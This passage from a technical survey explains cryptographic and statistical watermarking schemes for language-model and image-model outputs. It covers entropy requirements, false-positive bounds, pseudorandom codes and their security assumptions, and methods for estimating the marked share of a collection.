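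PMark (2026) can preserve the distribution of each sentence by dividing the candidates into equal halves and choosing between the halves at random. According to Sun and colleagues, the detector in this version must find the dividing points again by generating new candidates for every sentence. If it draws 64 for each, checking a ten-sentence text takes 640 sentence generations. The detector also needs both the model and the original prompt. This scheme moves much of the computation from the operator to whoever checks the text.

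### Measuring how much text is marked

Reliable evidence about a single text is sometimes unwelcome. Han and Hashimoto note that some people accused Anthropic of surveillance for using a watermark, and that users may paraphrase their text to avoid detection. Their Red-Green Sequence watermark therefore measures only what share of a collection is watermarked, which is often all a regulator or researcher wants to know.

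The idea comes from surveys about sensitive subjects. A researcher who asks people whether they have used illegal drugs can tell them to randomise some of their answers. Nobody can then be sure that a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher can still estimate the share of drug users because they know how often people randomise.

The watermark replaces the randomised answer with the keyed colour of a complete response. The generator returns every green response, and a red one with probability e^-ε, which at ε = 1 is the 37% of the earlier example. (This ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the false-positive bound in weak soundness.) If half the possible responses are green, the expected number of draws is

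1 / (½ + ½ × e^-ε).

This gives the earlier figure of 1.46 draws at ε = 1 and 1.76 at ε = 2. No setting can raise the number of draws above two.

For every key, the privacy guarantee keeps the probability of any response under the watermark between e^-ε and e^ε times its value in the original model. At ε = 1, these limits are 0.37 and 2.72. When half the responses are green, the actual changes are smaller, with green responses becoming 1.46 times as likely and red ones 0.54 times as likely.

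If one essay in a hundred is marked, learning that an essay is green raises the probability that it is marked from 1% to about 1.5%. A detector that flagged every green essay would also flag half the unmarked ones, so it would have b = 1. Even the operator, who knows the key, cannot use the colour to accuse a student.

In a large collection, the small differences add up. At ε = 1, about 73.1% of marked texts are green, compared with half of unmarked texts. The estimate is therefore

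marked share = (green share − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5).

If 546 of 1,000 texts are green, the estimated marked share is 0.046/0.231 ≈ 20%. This estimate works even if no individual text can be identified as marked, because chance variations largely cancel across the collection.

Han and Hashimoto tested this on collections of 2,000 web texts, using the first 50 tokens of each. At ε = 1, the mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points. The systematic error averaged only 0.4 points. The middle 90% of estimates extended about seven points on either side. At ε = 2, this narrowed to four points, but privacy was weaker.

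Another, harder test used only 100 essays, all answering the same prompt. At ε = 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The estimates were less accurate for programming tasks, especially when few of the texts were marked.

Measuring a small marked share requires a very large collection of texts. At ε = 1, the standard error is about 2.2 divided by the square root of the number of texts, so measuring a marked share of 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point requires nearly 190,000 texts. The method is better suited to estimating whether a fifth or a third of a conference's reviews came from a model than to searching for a few cases.

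Predictable responses cause an error that more data cannot remove. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the generator has to return it whether it is green or red. Such marked texts are green only half the time on average, so the estimate comes out too low. Han and Hashimoto reduce the error by colouring a larger share of all possible responses green, which makes the estimate vary more by chance. In their tests, this improved accuracy for large collections but often worsened it for small ones.

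Edits also lower the estimated share, because changing a single word gives the text a new, independent colour. Even a lightly edited response therefore counts as unmarked on average, and only texts copied unchanged contribute fully.

The privacy guarantee covers one response at a time. At ε = 1, a marked response provides about 0.16 bits of evidence on average, so around 60 responses from the same person provide ten bits. Someone who publishes that many unedited responses under one name could be identified as a user of the model with some confidence. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee does not extend to unlimited queries by one user. Reusing the same random choice for all of a person's texts would not help, because those texts would then have a persistent excess of one colour.

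## Marking each token through the model's own randomness

The software that runs a language model needs a random number to choose each token. If those numbers come from a secret key, the model still generates text in a single pass with its usual probabilities, and anyone with the key can later check whether the text fits the numbers. The main scheme of Christ and colleagues works this way. It makes false flags negligibly rare without discarding any text, but it needs far more entropy in each response than the redrawing loop does.

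### From tokens to bits

The scheme is simplest for a model that chooses between only two options, so the generator first converts tokens into bits. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to give each one its own code. To choose a token, the generator adds up the probabilities of all tokens whose code begins with 1 and sets the first bit to 1 with that total probability. It chooses each later bit the same way, considering only the tokens whose codes match the bits chosen so far, until one token is left after 17 bits.

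The probabilities of the 17 bits multiply to give the token's probability, so the conversion changes neither the model's distribution nor the entropy of the text. The model still runs once per token. The conversion needs around 100,000 additions per token, which is few compared with the billions of operations in one run of a large model. However, it took up most of the generation time in the unoptimised implementation that Fairoze and colleagues timed.

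### Choosing a bit with a keyed number

Suppose for now that the operator wants to mark only one response. The generator and the detector share a secret list of random numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, each uniform between 0 and 1. Let p_j be the model's probability that bit j is 1. The generator outputs

x_j = 1 if u_j ≤ p_j, and x_j = 0 otherwise.

If p_j is 0.7, the bit is 1 whenever u_j is at most 0.7, which happens 70% of the time. Every bit therefore keeps its ordinary probability for anyone who does not have the list. Ordinary sampling software makes the same comparison and then discards the random number. Since any value of u_j gives a valid bit, the generator never has to redraw a bit.

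The detector has the list but not the prompt, so it can't compute p_j. It can still use the fact that in marked text, ones tend to go with small values of u_j and zeros with large ones. It gives each bit the score

s_j = ln(1/u_j) if x_j = 1, and s_j = ln(1/(1 − u_j)) if x_j = 0,

and adds up the scores.

In unmarked text, the bit has no connection with u_j. The score is then ln(1/u) for a uniform u, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. In marked text, a one occurs only when u_j is at most p_j, and a zero only when it is larger. The average score is therefore

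∫ ln(1/u) du from 0 to p_j + ∫ ln(1/u) du from 0 to 1 − p_j = 1 − p_j ln p_j − (1 − p_j) ln(1 − p_j) = 1 + ln 2 × H(p_j),

where H(p_j) is the entropy of the bit. A fair coin flip scores 1.69 on average, a bit that is 99% certain scores 1.06, and a completely certain bit scores 1, the same as in unmarked text.

An average over all possible responses guarantees little about any one of them. But Christ and colleagues also show that, for any particular marked response x of L bits, the total score has the same distribution as

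ln 2 × H(x) + E₁ + E₂ + … + E_L,

where H(x) is the empirical entropy of the response and the E's are independent exponential variables with mean 1, just like the scores of unmarked text. This works because the exponential distribution has no memory. If bit j is 1, then u_j is at most p_j and the score is at least ln(1/p_j). The amount by which it exceeds this minimum has the same distribution as a completely new score. The watermark therefore raises the total by exactly 0.69 for each bit of empirical entropy and leaves the random variation as it was.

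### A fresh seed for every response

With only one list, the generator would give the same answer every time someone repeated a prompt. A pseudorandom function can supply a new list for each response, with u_j = F(k, r, j), as long as the label r is different each time. But getting r to the detector is difficult. If r were a counter, the detector would again have to try every value. The generator could use a random string instead, but it would have to write that string into the text, changing the output.

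Christ and colleagues take the label from the response itself:

1. The generator samples bits with true randomness and adds up their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, everything written so far becomes the seed r.
3. For each later bit j, the generator outputs 1 if F(k, r, j) ≤ p_j, and 0 otherwise.

With λ = 128 and two bits of entropy per token, the seed is about 64 tokens long. A response that ends before its entropy reaches λ bits contains no watermark.

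The scheme is undetectable as long as no seed occurs twice. The seed itself is ordinary model output, and after a new seed the values of F are indistinguishable from new random numbers. An old seed can occur again only if it has at least λ bits of empirical entropy under the current prompt, since otherwise the generator would not have stopped there. The model then writes it with probability at most 2^-λ. After t − 1 responses, the next one repeats an earlier seed with probability at most

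(t − 1) × 2^-λ.

Across a billion responses at λ = 128, the probability of any repetition is at most about 2^-69, even if an observer picks the prompts to provoke one.

The generator also has a strict time limit because it never loops. The standard argument for replacing a random oracle with a pseudorandom function therefore applies without the restriction to b = O(log λ) that the redrawing loop needs.

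### Testing every prefix

The detector can't tell where the seed ends, because that depends on the model's probabilities. It therefore tries the first bit as the seed, then the first two bits, then the first three, and scores the remaining bits each time. If n bits remain, it flags the text when their total score exceeds

n + λ√n.

In unmarked text, the total has mean n and standard deviation √n, so the threshold is λ standard deviations above the mean.

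This moves work from the generator to the detector. A 1,000-token text has 17,000 bits and 17,000 prefixes, so the detector evaluates F about 145 million times. At ten million evaluations per second, that takes around 15 seconds, whereas the redrawing scheme needs only one hash.

To bound the false-positive rate, Christ and colleagues prove that the sum of n independent exponential variables with mean 1 reaches n + √(τn) with probability at most (4/5)^√τ. Setting τ = λ² gives the detector's threshold, and the union bound over all prefixes gives

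Pr[ false flag ] ≤ L × (4/5)^λ.

The rate of false flags is negligible, so the scheme is fully sound, not just weakly sound. For λ = 128 and 17,000 bits, the formula gives only about 2^-27, but the true rate is much lower. Under a random oracle, the most likely false flag comes from the test that scores only the last bit, and a single bit scores above 129 with probability e^-129, about 2^-186.

The guarantee that marked text is detected requires an empirical entropy of

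t(L) = (4/ln 2) × λ√L ≈ 5.8 × λ√L.

Half of this more than covers the seed, which uses at most 2λ bits unless a single bit was extremely unlikely. The other half raises the score by 2λ√L, at least twice the distance between the mean and the threshold. The detector then misses the text only if the random part of the score falls λ standard deviations below its mean, which has probability at most e^(−λ²/2).

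At λ = 128, the simplified scheme needs 768 bits of entropy, regardless of the response's length. The main scheme needs about 96,000 bits for a 1,000-token text, but even completely random tokens would provide fewer than 17,000. If each token carries two bits, the theorem applies only to responses of at least about 2.3 million tokens. The theorem shows what is possible as texts and keys grow, but chatbot responses are too short for it to apply.

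### A thousand tokens at b = 20

The requirement is so high mainly because λ sets both the seed's length in bits and the detector's threshold in standard deviations. The seed needs λ bits so that it never repeats, but an operator can choose the threshold separately to get a particular false-positive rate.

The proof of the tail bound also gives a better result than its statement. Whenever τ is at most n, it shows that unmarked text reaches n + √(τn) with probability at most

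(4/5)^τ,

without the square root in the exponent. To use this version, the detector should only test prefixes that leave at least τ bits to score.

Suppose the operator wants b = 20 for a text of 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 bits. The detector runs about 2^14 tests, so each may raise a false flag with probability at most 2^-34. This requires (4/5)^τ ≤ 2^-34, which gives τ ≈ 106. Suffixes of 106 bits or less, about six tokens, are therefore left out. For the longest suffixes, the score has to exceed its mean by

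√(106 × 17,000) ≈ 1,340.

Since each bit of entropy adds 0.69 to the score, the marked part needs about 1,940 bits of entropy, or 1.9 bits per token. The seed needs additional entropy.

The same calculation for other values of b shows how the cost grows:

| b | Required excess score | Entropy per token, without the seed | Mean draws in the redrawing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,130 | 1.6 bits | 1,024 |
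| 20 | 1,340 | 1.9 bits | 1 million |
| 40 | 1,690 | 2.4 bits | 1 trillion |
| 128 | 2,740 | 4.0 bits | 3 × 10^38 |

Raising b from 20 to 21 requires about 28 more bits of entropy in the whole text but no additional generation time, whereas in the redrawing loop it adds a million draws.

With the entropy in the table, the average score of marked texts equals the threshold, so the detector would catch only about half of them. To catch 99% at b = 20, a text needs about 440 more bits of entropy. A 128-bit seed brings the total to about 2.5 bits per token, which is a lot for factual or formulaic writing.

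Short texts need more entropy per token because the required excess grows only with the square root of the length. At b = 20, again without the seed or the safety margin, a text of 250 tokens needs 3.8 bits per token and one of 4,000 tokens needs 1.0 bits.

Some of this is easy to save. The proof starts from a sharper bound,

e^(−n(z − ln(1 + z))), with z = √(τ/n),

and using it directly lowers the required excess in the example from 1,340 to about 910, or 1.3 bits per token. Christ and colleagues also suggest a Huffman code, which gives common tokens shorter codes. If this reduced the average from 17 bits to ten, the simpler bound would require 1.5 bits per token instead of 1.9.

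Shorter codes help because every coded bit adds the same amount of random variation to the score, even if the model gave that bit's value a probability of 1. In a text with two bits of entropy per token, most of the 17 bits are nearly predictable and add almost nothing but noise. The same random variation produces the √L in the entropy threshold.

A detector that had the prompt and the model could avoid the noise altogether by checking whether every bit is the one the generator would have chosen with the key. A fixed, unmarked text passes this check with probability 2^-H(x), so 34 bits of entropy after the seed would be enough for b = 20, even with 2^14 prefixes to try. Without the model's probabilities, the detector needs more than 50 times as much entropy.

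### Recognising a copied passage

The detector described so far needs the beginning of the response. If a student leaves out the first sentence or changes a word in it, the detector can't recover the seed, and the rest of the text looks unmarked. After the seed, replacing a token affects only its own 17 scores, but inserting or deleting a token shifts all later bits to new positions, where they no longer match their random numbers.

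Christ and colleagues therefore define a stronger guarantee, substring completeness, which requires the detector to recognise every unbroken passage of a marked response whose empirical entropy reaches the threshold for its length. To calculate a passage's empirical entropy, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token after all the text before it, and add up the results.

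To achieve this, the generator keeps replacing the seed. It samples a first block normally until the block's entropy reaches (2/ln 2) × λ√ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the block in bits. This block is the seed for the second one. When the second block has collected enough entropy, it becomes the seed for the third, and so on. Each block after the first thus carries a mark and also supplies the seed for the next. (The printed algorithm needs two small corrections. The length counter has to start at one, or the first seed is a single bit. The generator also has to count positions from the seed, or a passage from the middle of a response won't match its random numbers.)

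A copied passage may begin in the middle of a block. It then needs to contain the rest of that block, a complete block to serve as the seed, and the complete block after it. This doubles the entropy threshold to

(8/ln 2) × λ√L ≈ 11.5 × λ√L,

where L is now the length of the passage.

The detector has to try every possible start and end of a seed and every possible end of the marked block, up to L³ combinations. For 17,000 bits, the union bound loses 42 bits instead of 14, and the detector would evaluate F about 800 billion times, which takes nearly a day at ten million evaluations per second. Letting seeds end only at the end of a token would considerably reduce both the loss and the running time, and extending a seed to the end of a token cannot reduce its entropy.

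The definition of substring completeness covers one response to one prompt, but people usually ask several times and combine the answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme still works in this case. Suppose a user could remove the watermark using q prompts while keeping a sufficiently long passage from one of the responses. An attacker with access to only one marked response could then guess which response the passage will come from and simulate the others with their own random numbers. The guess is right with probability 1/q, and the user would notice the difference only if a seed repeated. An attack with many prompts therefore implies an attack with one, which the original theorem rules out.

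However, *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* points out that the scheme cannot tolerate changes to even a small fraction of the passage's tokens, though it works for text with very little entropy per token. Since the entropy threshold grows with √L, the entropy required per token approaches zero as the text gets longer.

A user can also avoid the watermark without editing anything. Christ and colleagues consider models that let the user specify how a response begins. An attacker asks for a response, keeps only the first token, asks the model to continue from there, and repeats this until the text is finished. Under any undetectable scheme, each token must have practically the same distribution as it would without the watermark, so the finished text is unmarked. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, this attack would have raised the price of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to $960.

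The attack is much cheaper against this scheme because the whole seed is unmarked. With λ = 128 and two bits of entropy per token, the attacker can request 64 tokens at a time. That takes 125 requests instead of 8,000 and would have cost about $15 at the same prices.

### Why predictable responses must stay unmarked

Christ and colleagues prove that no undetectable scheme can mark responses with very little entropy, because an observer can sample such responses until their frequencies reveal the mark.

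Suppose someone asks a model for a random number between 1 and 1,000, and the model chooses each with equal probability. Every answer has about ten bits of entropy. A detector with b = 5 is allowed to flag only about 31 of the 1,000 numbers, on average over keys. If the generator marks every answer, it can return only the flagged numbers. Anyone who asks a few hundred times will notice that most numbers never come up.

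More generally, suppose the marked model gives flagged responses of at most t bits with a noticeable probability δ. Because the scheme is sound, the original model almost never gives them, so the two distributions differ by about δ. With at most 2^t such responses to count, an observer needs roughly

2^t/δ²

samples to see the difference. With t = 10 and δ = 0.2, about 25,000 samples are enough. With t = 128, no observer could collect enough samples for this method. (The paper's proof asks for each frequency to within 10^-λ, which would take far more samples than it allows, but an error well below δ is sufficient.)

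To remain undetectable to every efficient observer, a scheme therefore needs an entropy threshold that grows faster than log λ. Against observers who make up to 2^λ queries, the threshold must be around λ. The simplified scheme's threshold is within a factor of about six of that, but the scheme is only weakly sound.

The lower bound does not depend on the length of the text, so it does not explain the factor of √L in the main scheme. Christ and colleagues leave open whether a sound and efficient scheme can avoid this factor. Later schemes based on pseudorandom codes tolerate more editing, but in the version that Cohen and colleagues analyse, the threshold grows in proportion to L.

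## Pseudorandom codes

The main scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir needs an exact copy of the seed, so changing a word every few lines removes the watermark. A pseudorandom code replaces the seed with a pattern that survives such changes. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced these codes in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*.

An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can still read it after some symbols have changed. The redundancy usually makes codewords easy to recognise. In a pseudorandom code, only the holder of the key can recognise them. A watermark has just one message to send ("this text is marked"), so the decoder only has to accept or reject a string. The code must meet three requirements:

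- Pseudorandomness: without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell codewords from fresh random strings, however many it sees.
- Robustness: the decoder accepts a codeword after a specified amount of damage, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: as with watermarks, the decoder accepts any fixed string with only negligible probability over the choice of key.

### Hidden parity checks

In the code of Christ and Gunn, the key is a list of r parity checks. Each check names t positions in an n-bit string, and a string passes if an even number of those positions contain a 1. The encoder picks a random string that passes every check, flips a small share of its bits at random, and combines the result with a random mask z that stays the same for the life of the key. The decoder removes the mask and counts failed checks. A random string fails about half of them. A codeword fails fewer,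 so the decoder accepts if the number of failures is below

(½ − r^(-1/4)) × r.

If each bit is wrong with probability η, a check on t bits passes with probability ½ + ½ × (1 − 2η)^t. With a fifth of the bits wrong, this is 60.8% at t = 3 but only 50.04% at t = 14, so small checks tolerate much more damage. But they are also easier for an attacker to find, because there are fewer sets of t positions to try. Christ and Gunn let t grow in proportion to log n as a compromise.

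The mask is needed for soundness. The all-zeros string passes every parity check under every key, so without a mask the decoder would always accept it.

### From codeword to text

The generator converts tokens into bits as before and then takes these steps:

1. Draw a fresh codeword.
2. For the next bit of the response, get the probability p that the model would make it a 1.
3. If p ≤ ½, output 1 with probability 2p when the codeword bit is 1, and output 0 when it is 0. If p > ½, output 1 when the codeword bit is 1, and output 1 with probability 2p − 1 when it is 0.
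4. Go on to the next codeword bit, and draw a new codeword after n bits.

When p = 0.3, for example, the generator outputs a 1 with probability 0.6 if the codeword bit is 1, and never if it is 0. Half of all codeword bits are 1, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 0.3. The generator has a valid output whichever codeword bit comes next, so it never has to redraw. It runs the model once per token and has a strict time limit.

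Undetectability follows from the pseudorandomness of the codewords. If truly random strings replaced the codewords, the responses would have exactly the model's distribution. An observer who could tell watermarked responses from ordinary ones could therefore tell codewords from random strings.

The generated text is a noisy copy of the codeword. If the less likely value of a bit has probability m, the bit agrees with the codeword with probability ½ + m. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 always agrees, a bit that is 90% certain agrees 60% of the time, and a completely predictable bit agrees half the time. The decoder handles these mismatches in the same way as later edits to the text, and it doesn't need the prompt or the model.

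The first version of the proof contained a mistake. A long response contains several codewords, and the text that carries the first one influences the model's probabilities for the next. The damage to a later codeword could therefore depend on the key, which the robustness guarantee did not allow. Christ and Gunn fixed this by giving each codeword its own additional mask.

### False flags and the detector's work

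For a text chosen without knowledge of the key, the mask turns whatever the decoder tests into a uniformly random string. Each of the r checks then fails like an independent coin flip (if no check follows from the others, which is almost certain). By Hoeffding's inequality, one test accepts with probability at most

exp(−2√r).

Take a code of 16,384 bits, which covers 964 tokens at 17 bits each, with r = 0.99n. The bound is about 2^-367.

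The detector has to run many tests because it doesn't know where a codeword begins or which additional mask it uses. For a text of 17,000 bits with two possible masks, it runs up to 34,000 tests. To allow for deletions, it must also try different lengths, which raises the number to about 560 million. Even then, the union bound keeps the false-positive probability at or below 2^-338. Computation is a bigger problem, since each test reads about 49,000 bits at t = 3. The detector reads up to 1.7 billion bits if it doesn't allow for deletions and 27 trillion if it does.

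### How much entropy a codeword needs

Suppose the code tolerates any damage to at most a share ½ − ε of its bits. Christ and Gunn prove that the detector then recognises every unbroken passage of L bits, except with negligible probability, if the passage has an empirical entropy of at least

4√ε × L + 2√2 × n.

The first term guarantees that at least one complete codeword in the passage has 4√ε bits of entropy per coded bit, which is enough to keep its errors below the limit. The second term allows for incomplete codewords at both ends. Since ε is constant, the threshold grows linearly in L, faster than the main scheme's λ√L.

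The requirement is also high at realistic lengths. Suppose an operator has a code of 16,384 bits, knows where the codeword begins, and relaxes the decoder's threshold to b = 20 for a single test. The share of failed checks must then be about 2.1 percentage points below one half. On average, a marked text gets there only if

(average of 2m)^t ≥ 0.041.

A bit whose less likely value has probability m has at least 2m bits of entropy, which gives a minimum for the whole text:

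| Positions per check (t) | Sets an attacker would have to try | Minimum entropy per coded bit | Minimum entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2^39 | 0.35 bits | 5.9 bits |
| 4 | 2^51 | 0.45 bits | 7.7 bits |
| 7 | 2^86 | 0.63 bits | 10.8 bits |
| 14 | 2^160 | 0.80 bits | 13.5 bits |

The bits the encoder flips on purpose raise these figures further. The main scheme needed about 1.9 bits per token for the same b and nearly the same length, plus a seed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, tested the text scheme on DeepSeek and found the same problem. At reasonable text quality, the tokens had too little entropy for the original decoder to find the mark.

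Christ and Gunn mention an alternative that puts only one codeword bit into each token. That bit can have close to one bit of entropy if the coding suits the text, but a 16,384-bit codeword then takes 16,384 tokens.

### Insertions, deletions and the limits of editing

Random substitutions weaken the signal gradually. If an editor flips each bit with probability q, the average of 2m shrinks to 1 − 2q times its original value, so flipping a tenth of the bits removes a fifth of the signal. In theory, one can design the code for any q below one half.

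Deletions are harder to handle because they shift everything that follows. A user can ask the model to insert emojis at random places and then delete them. To make the code survive deletions, Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a random block of bits whose majority has the right value. After some random deletions, the decoder divides the text into equal blocks again, and most majorities are still more likely right than wrong. But each block needs more than n bits, so the length of the code grows faster than n². The proof also assumes that the errors from generation behave like independent coin flips.

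Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that this assumption contradicts decades of linguistics, since earlier words strongly influence later ones. Their scheme does not need it and withstands a constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions, even if an adversary chooses them. It treats each symbol of the text as an index to a position in a binary codeword. A symbol points to the same position wherever it appears in the text, so deleting one does not change where the others point.

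This requires a vocabulary that grows polynomially with λ. At λ = 128, GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens is about λ^2.4, and an operator could enlarge it by treating neighbouring tokens as one. But the text's entropy must then be a constant fraction of the maximum the vocabulary allows, so a larger vocabulary requires more entropy.

Later work relaxes one condition or the other. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) constructs codes for edits over alphabets of constant size. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, work with whole tokens and require only that a constant fraction of them have one bit of entropy each, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Their comparison of the main results, slightly simplified, looks like this:

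| Scheme | Entropy required | Changes tolerated | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Grows with log of vocabulary size | Just under half of bits, at random | Subexponential LPN |
| Golowich and Moitra | Grows with log λ or faster | Constant fraction of any edits | Local weak pseudorandom functions |
| *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* | Grows with log of vocabulary size | Small constant fraction of any edits | Permuted codes |
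| Mazor and colleagues | Constant | Just under half of tokens, at random | Subexponential LPN |

The entropy column refers to the tokens in a sufficiently long passage.

No code for binary text can tolerate changes to more than about half of the bits. Replacing every bit with a coin flip changes about half of them and leaves a random string, which a sound detector must not flag. The theorem of Francati and colleagues shows that this limit holds even for detectors with many false positives. With an alphabet of q symbols, random replacement changes about 1 − 1/q of the text, so a large vocabulary leaves room for more editing. But this only helps if the model uses the vocabulary. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only "Zero" or "One", with equal probability. Changing up to half of its tokens can produce half of all the sequences it could have written, so the limit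 is again one half, however many other tokens the vocabulary contains.

### The open question of 2023

The redrawing loop has an entropy threshold that depends only on λ. The main scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir has negligible false positives and a strict time limit. They asked whether one scheme could have all three properties, or whether a stronger lower bound rules this out.

The later theorems leave this open, since they all require entropy linear in L. Christ and Gunn's scheme has this requirement, as does Golowich and Moitra's. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) describes an undetectable scheme in which every (λ + 1)th bit depends on a secret selection of earlier bits. It needs more than 0.81 bits of entropy per coded bit and a length of at least order λ³ log λ, which is around 15 million bits at λ = 128, ignoring constants. The scheme Mazor and colleagues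 described in April 2026 still needs a constant fraction of tokens to have one bit of entropy each. Research since 2023 has mostly made watermarks more robust to editing, but the resulting schemes need more entropy.

With a random oracle and unlimited time, the redrawing loop could use b = λ at the same threshold, so the obstacle is generation time rather than a shortage of entropy.

Redrawing block by block appears to get around it, at least on paper. Suppose the generator writes until it has collected 6λ bits of new entropy, redraws this block until a keyed hash of the whole response so far is b zeros, and then starts the next block. The detector hashes every prefix of the text and counts how many give b zeros. In an unmarked text with L prefixes, at least j of them do so with probability at most

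(L × 2^-b)^j.

If 2^b is about λ × L, this probability is λ^-j, which is negligible if j grows with λ, even as slowly as log λ. Each block takes a polynomial number of draws. A strict limit on the draws occasionally leaves a block unmarked, but the operator can require 2j blocks and flag a text when j of them match. If the limit is high enough, the probability that more than half the blocks are left unmarked is also negligible. The threshold is then of order λ log λ, regardless of length.

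This is a proof sketch, not a published theorem, and it would not help a chatbot. Because 2^b must exceed L, a 1,000-token response would need more than 1,000 draws per block. Changing the first word would also remove the mark.

### Images

Pseudorandom codes work much better for images than for text. A diffusion model starts from a grid of random numbers, the initial latent, and gradually turns it into a picture. Each number follows a normal distribution centered at zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song use a codeword to set the signs. Each sign has a full bit of entropy, so embedding the codeword causes no errors.

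The model generates the image as usual from this starting point. The extra work is computing one codeword, which takes very little computation compared with running the model. The detector estimates the initial latent by running the process approximately backwards, and the code has to correct the errors in this estimate.

A 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion starts from 16,384 numbers, as many as there are bits in the code in the text example. Christ and Gunn's decoder would therefore falsely flag a fixed image with probability at most about 2^-367. It needs only one test because the position of every bit is known. With the threshold relaxed to b = 20, it could tolerate errors in roughly a third of the signs at t = 3, or a tenth at t = 14, minus any noise the encoder adds.

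Gunn, Zhao and Song tested the watermark on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that it preserved image quality, unlike every earlier scheme they tried. They also trained an image classifier to detect the watermark, but it could not tell marked from unmarked images.

Robustness has proved less certain. Francati and colleagues report that cropping and resizing an image can flip about half of the signs, which is the codes' limit, and that this removes the watermark while the image still looks intact.

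### What the security rests on

The main scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir needs only a pseudorandom function, which cryptographers can build from very weak assumptions. But *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) proves that pseudorandom codes cannot be built from general-purpose cryptographic tools used as black boxes, so each construction relies on the hardness of a more specific problem.

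For Christ and Gunn this is learning parity with noise (LPN). Take a public random matrix of bits, multiply it by a secret vector, and flip a constant share of the resulting bits at random. The LPN assumption holds that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the outcome from random bits. Their proof needs one of two versions:

- LPN is hard even for algorithms that run in time 2^O(√n), the "subexponential" assumption in the table.
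- LPN is hard for polynomial-time algorithms, and so is the planted XOR problem, which asks whether a set of strings secretly satisfies a sparse parity check.

An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the second version was false as first stated, because a known theorem gives a way to solve planted XOR with that many strings. Christ and Gunn reduced the number of strings, which avoids the attack and keeps their results. The error did not affect the first version.

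Golowich and Moitra instead assume that there are pseudorandom functions whose output depends on only a few input bits and looks random on random inputs. They consider this a weaker assumption. A permuted code is an ordinary error-correcting code with its positions secretly shuffled and noise added. The security of permuted codes is a newer conjecture, and Christ and Gunn note that it is false for some codes.

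Even if LPN is hard, the sparse checks are a weakness. With t proportional to log n, an attacker can search for them in quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which is far less than cryptographers normally require. At practical sizes, Wang and colleagues put the security of the image scheme below 46 bits, meaning that an attacker needs fewer than 2^46 operations to detect the watermark, and only 2^22 in some settings. For text, they show that codes of up to 2^17 bits give at most 75 bits of security against removal, whatever the parameters. Reaching the usual 128 bits of security would take codewords of more than 2^24 bits, about a million tokens at 17 bits each.

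These attacks threaten undetectability and robustness, and Wang and colleagues did not target soundness. The bound on false flags would hold even if LPN were completely broken, because it follows from the random mask without any hardness assumption. However, someone who had recovered the checks and the mask could write new text that the detector accepts.

The cryptanalysis has led to advice on parameters and a revised way to generate keys, but newer schemes still rely on the same underlying assumption. Mazor and colleagues relied on subexponential LPN in April 2026. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (August 2026) builds on the same kind of secret-key code, and the codes it cites also rely on subexponential LPN. A faster algorithm for LPN would therefore weaken the newest schemes along with the original one.

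## Statistical token watermarks and the speed of speculative sampling

Google and Anthropic watermark their chatbots' text with simpler methods than pseudorandom codes. The model still writes each response in one pass, and every token with some entropy adds a little evidence of the watermark. Operators give up provable undetectability, and the stated false-positive rates depend on assumptions that ordinary text can violate. These watermarks also interfere with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up generation.

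### Marking a token without redrawing

The best-known methods compute a random seed for each token from the secret key and the few tokens before it. A detector that has the key needs only the text to recompute these seeds.

The red-green method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses the seed to divide the vocabulary into red and green tokens. As Han and Hashimoto restate it, the generator multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ and rescales the total to 1. A large δ gives strong evidence of the watermark but changes the text. For example, if a green token has a 1% chance and a red token has a 99% chance, setting δ = 2 raises the green token's chance to about 7%, which matters if that token is a factual mistake.

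Scott Aaronson's method, which he proposed in 2022, keeps every token's usual probability on average over keys. The seed gives each token w in the vocabulary a number U_w between 0 and 1, and the generator picks the token with the largest

U_w^(1/P_w),

where P_w is the model's probability for w. This is known as the Gumbel method. The detector looks up U for each token in the text and adds up the scores ln(1/(1 − U)). An unmarked token scores 1 on average. A marked token scores 1.5 if its probability was 1/2 and 2.08 if it was 1/4. The main scheme of Christ and colleagues chooses bits in a similar way but takes its seed from a much longer stretch of text.

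SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe, holds a knockout tournament for each token. The seed assigns every token a 0 or a 1 for each round. Candidates drawn with the model's probabilities meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and chance decides ties. A tournament of 30 rounds would need about a billion candidates, but software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly. A round changes the probability of token w from P_w to

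P_w × (1 + g_w − G),

where g_w is the token's digit and G is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. If "grey" has probability 60% and digit 1, and "overcast" has 40% and digit 0, one round raises "grey" to 84%. With the digits reversed it falls to 36%, so the average stays at 60%.

The detector averages the digits of the tokens in the text. In unmarked text of n tokens with m rounds, the average is 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√(mn)). The detector computes a text's p-value from how far its average is above 1/2. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, it can flag texts with at least 52.0% ones for b = 10, or 53.1% for b = 20.

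### How evidence grows with length

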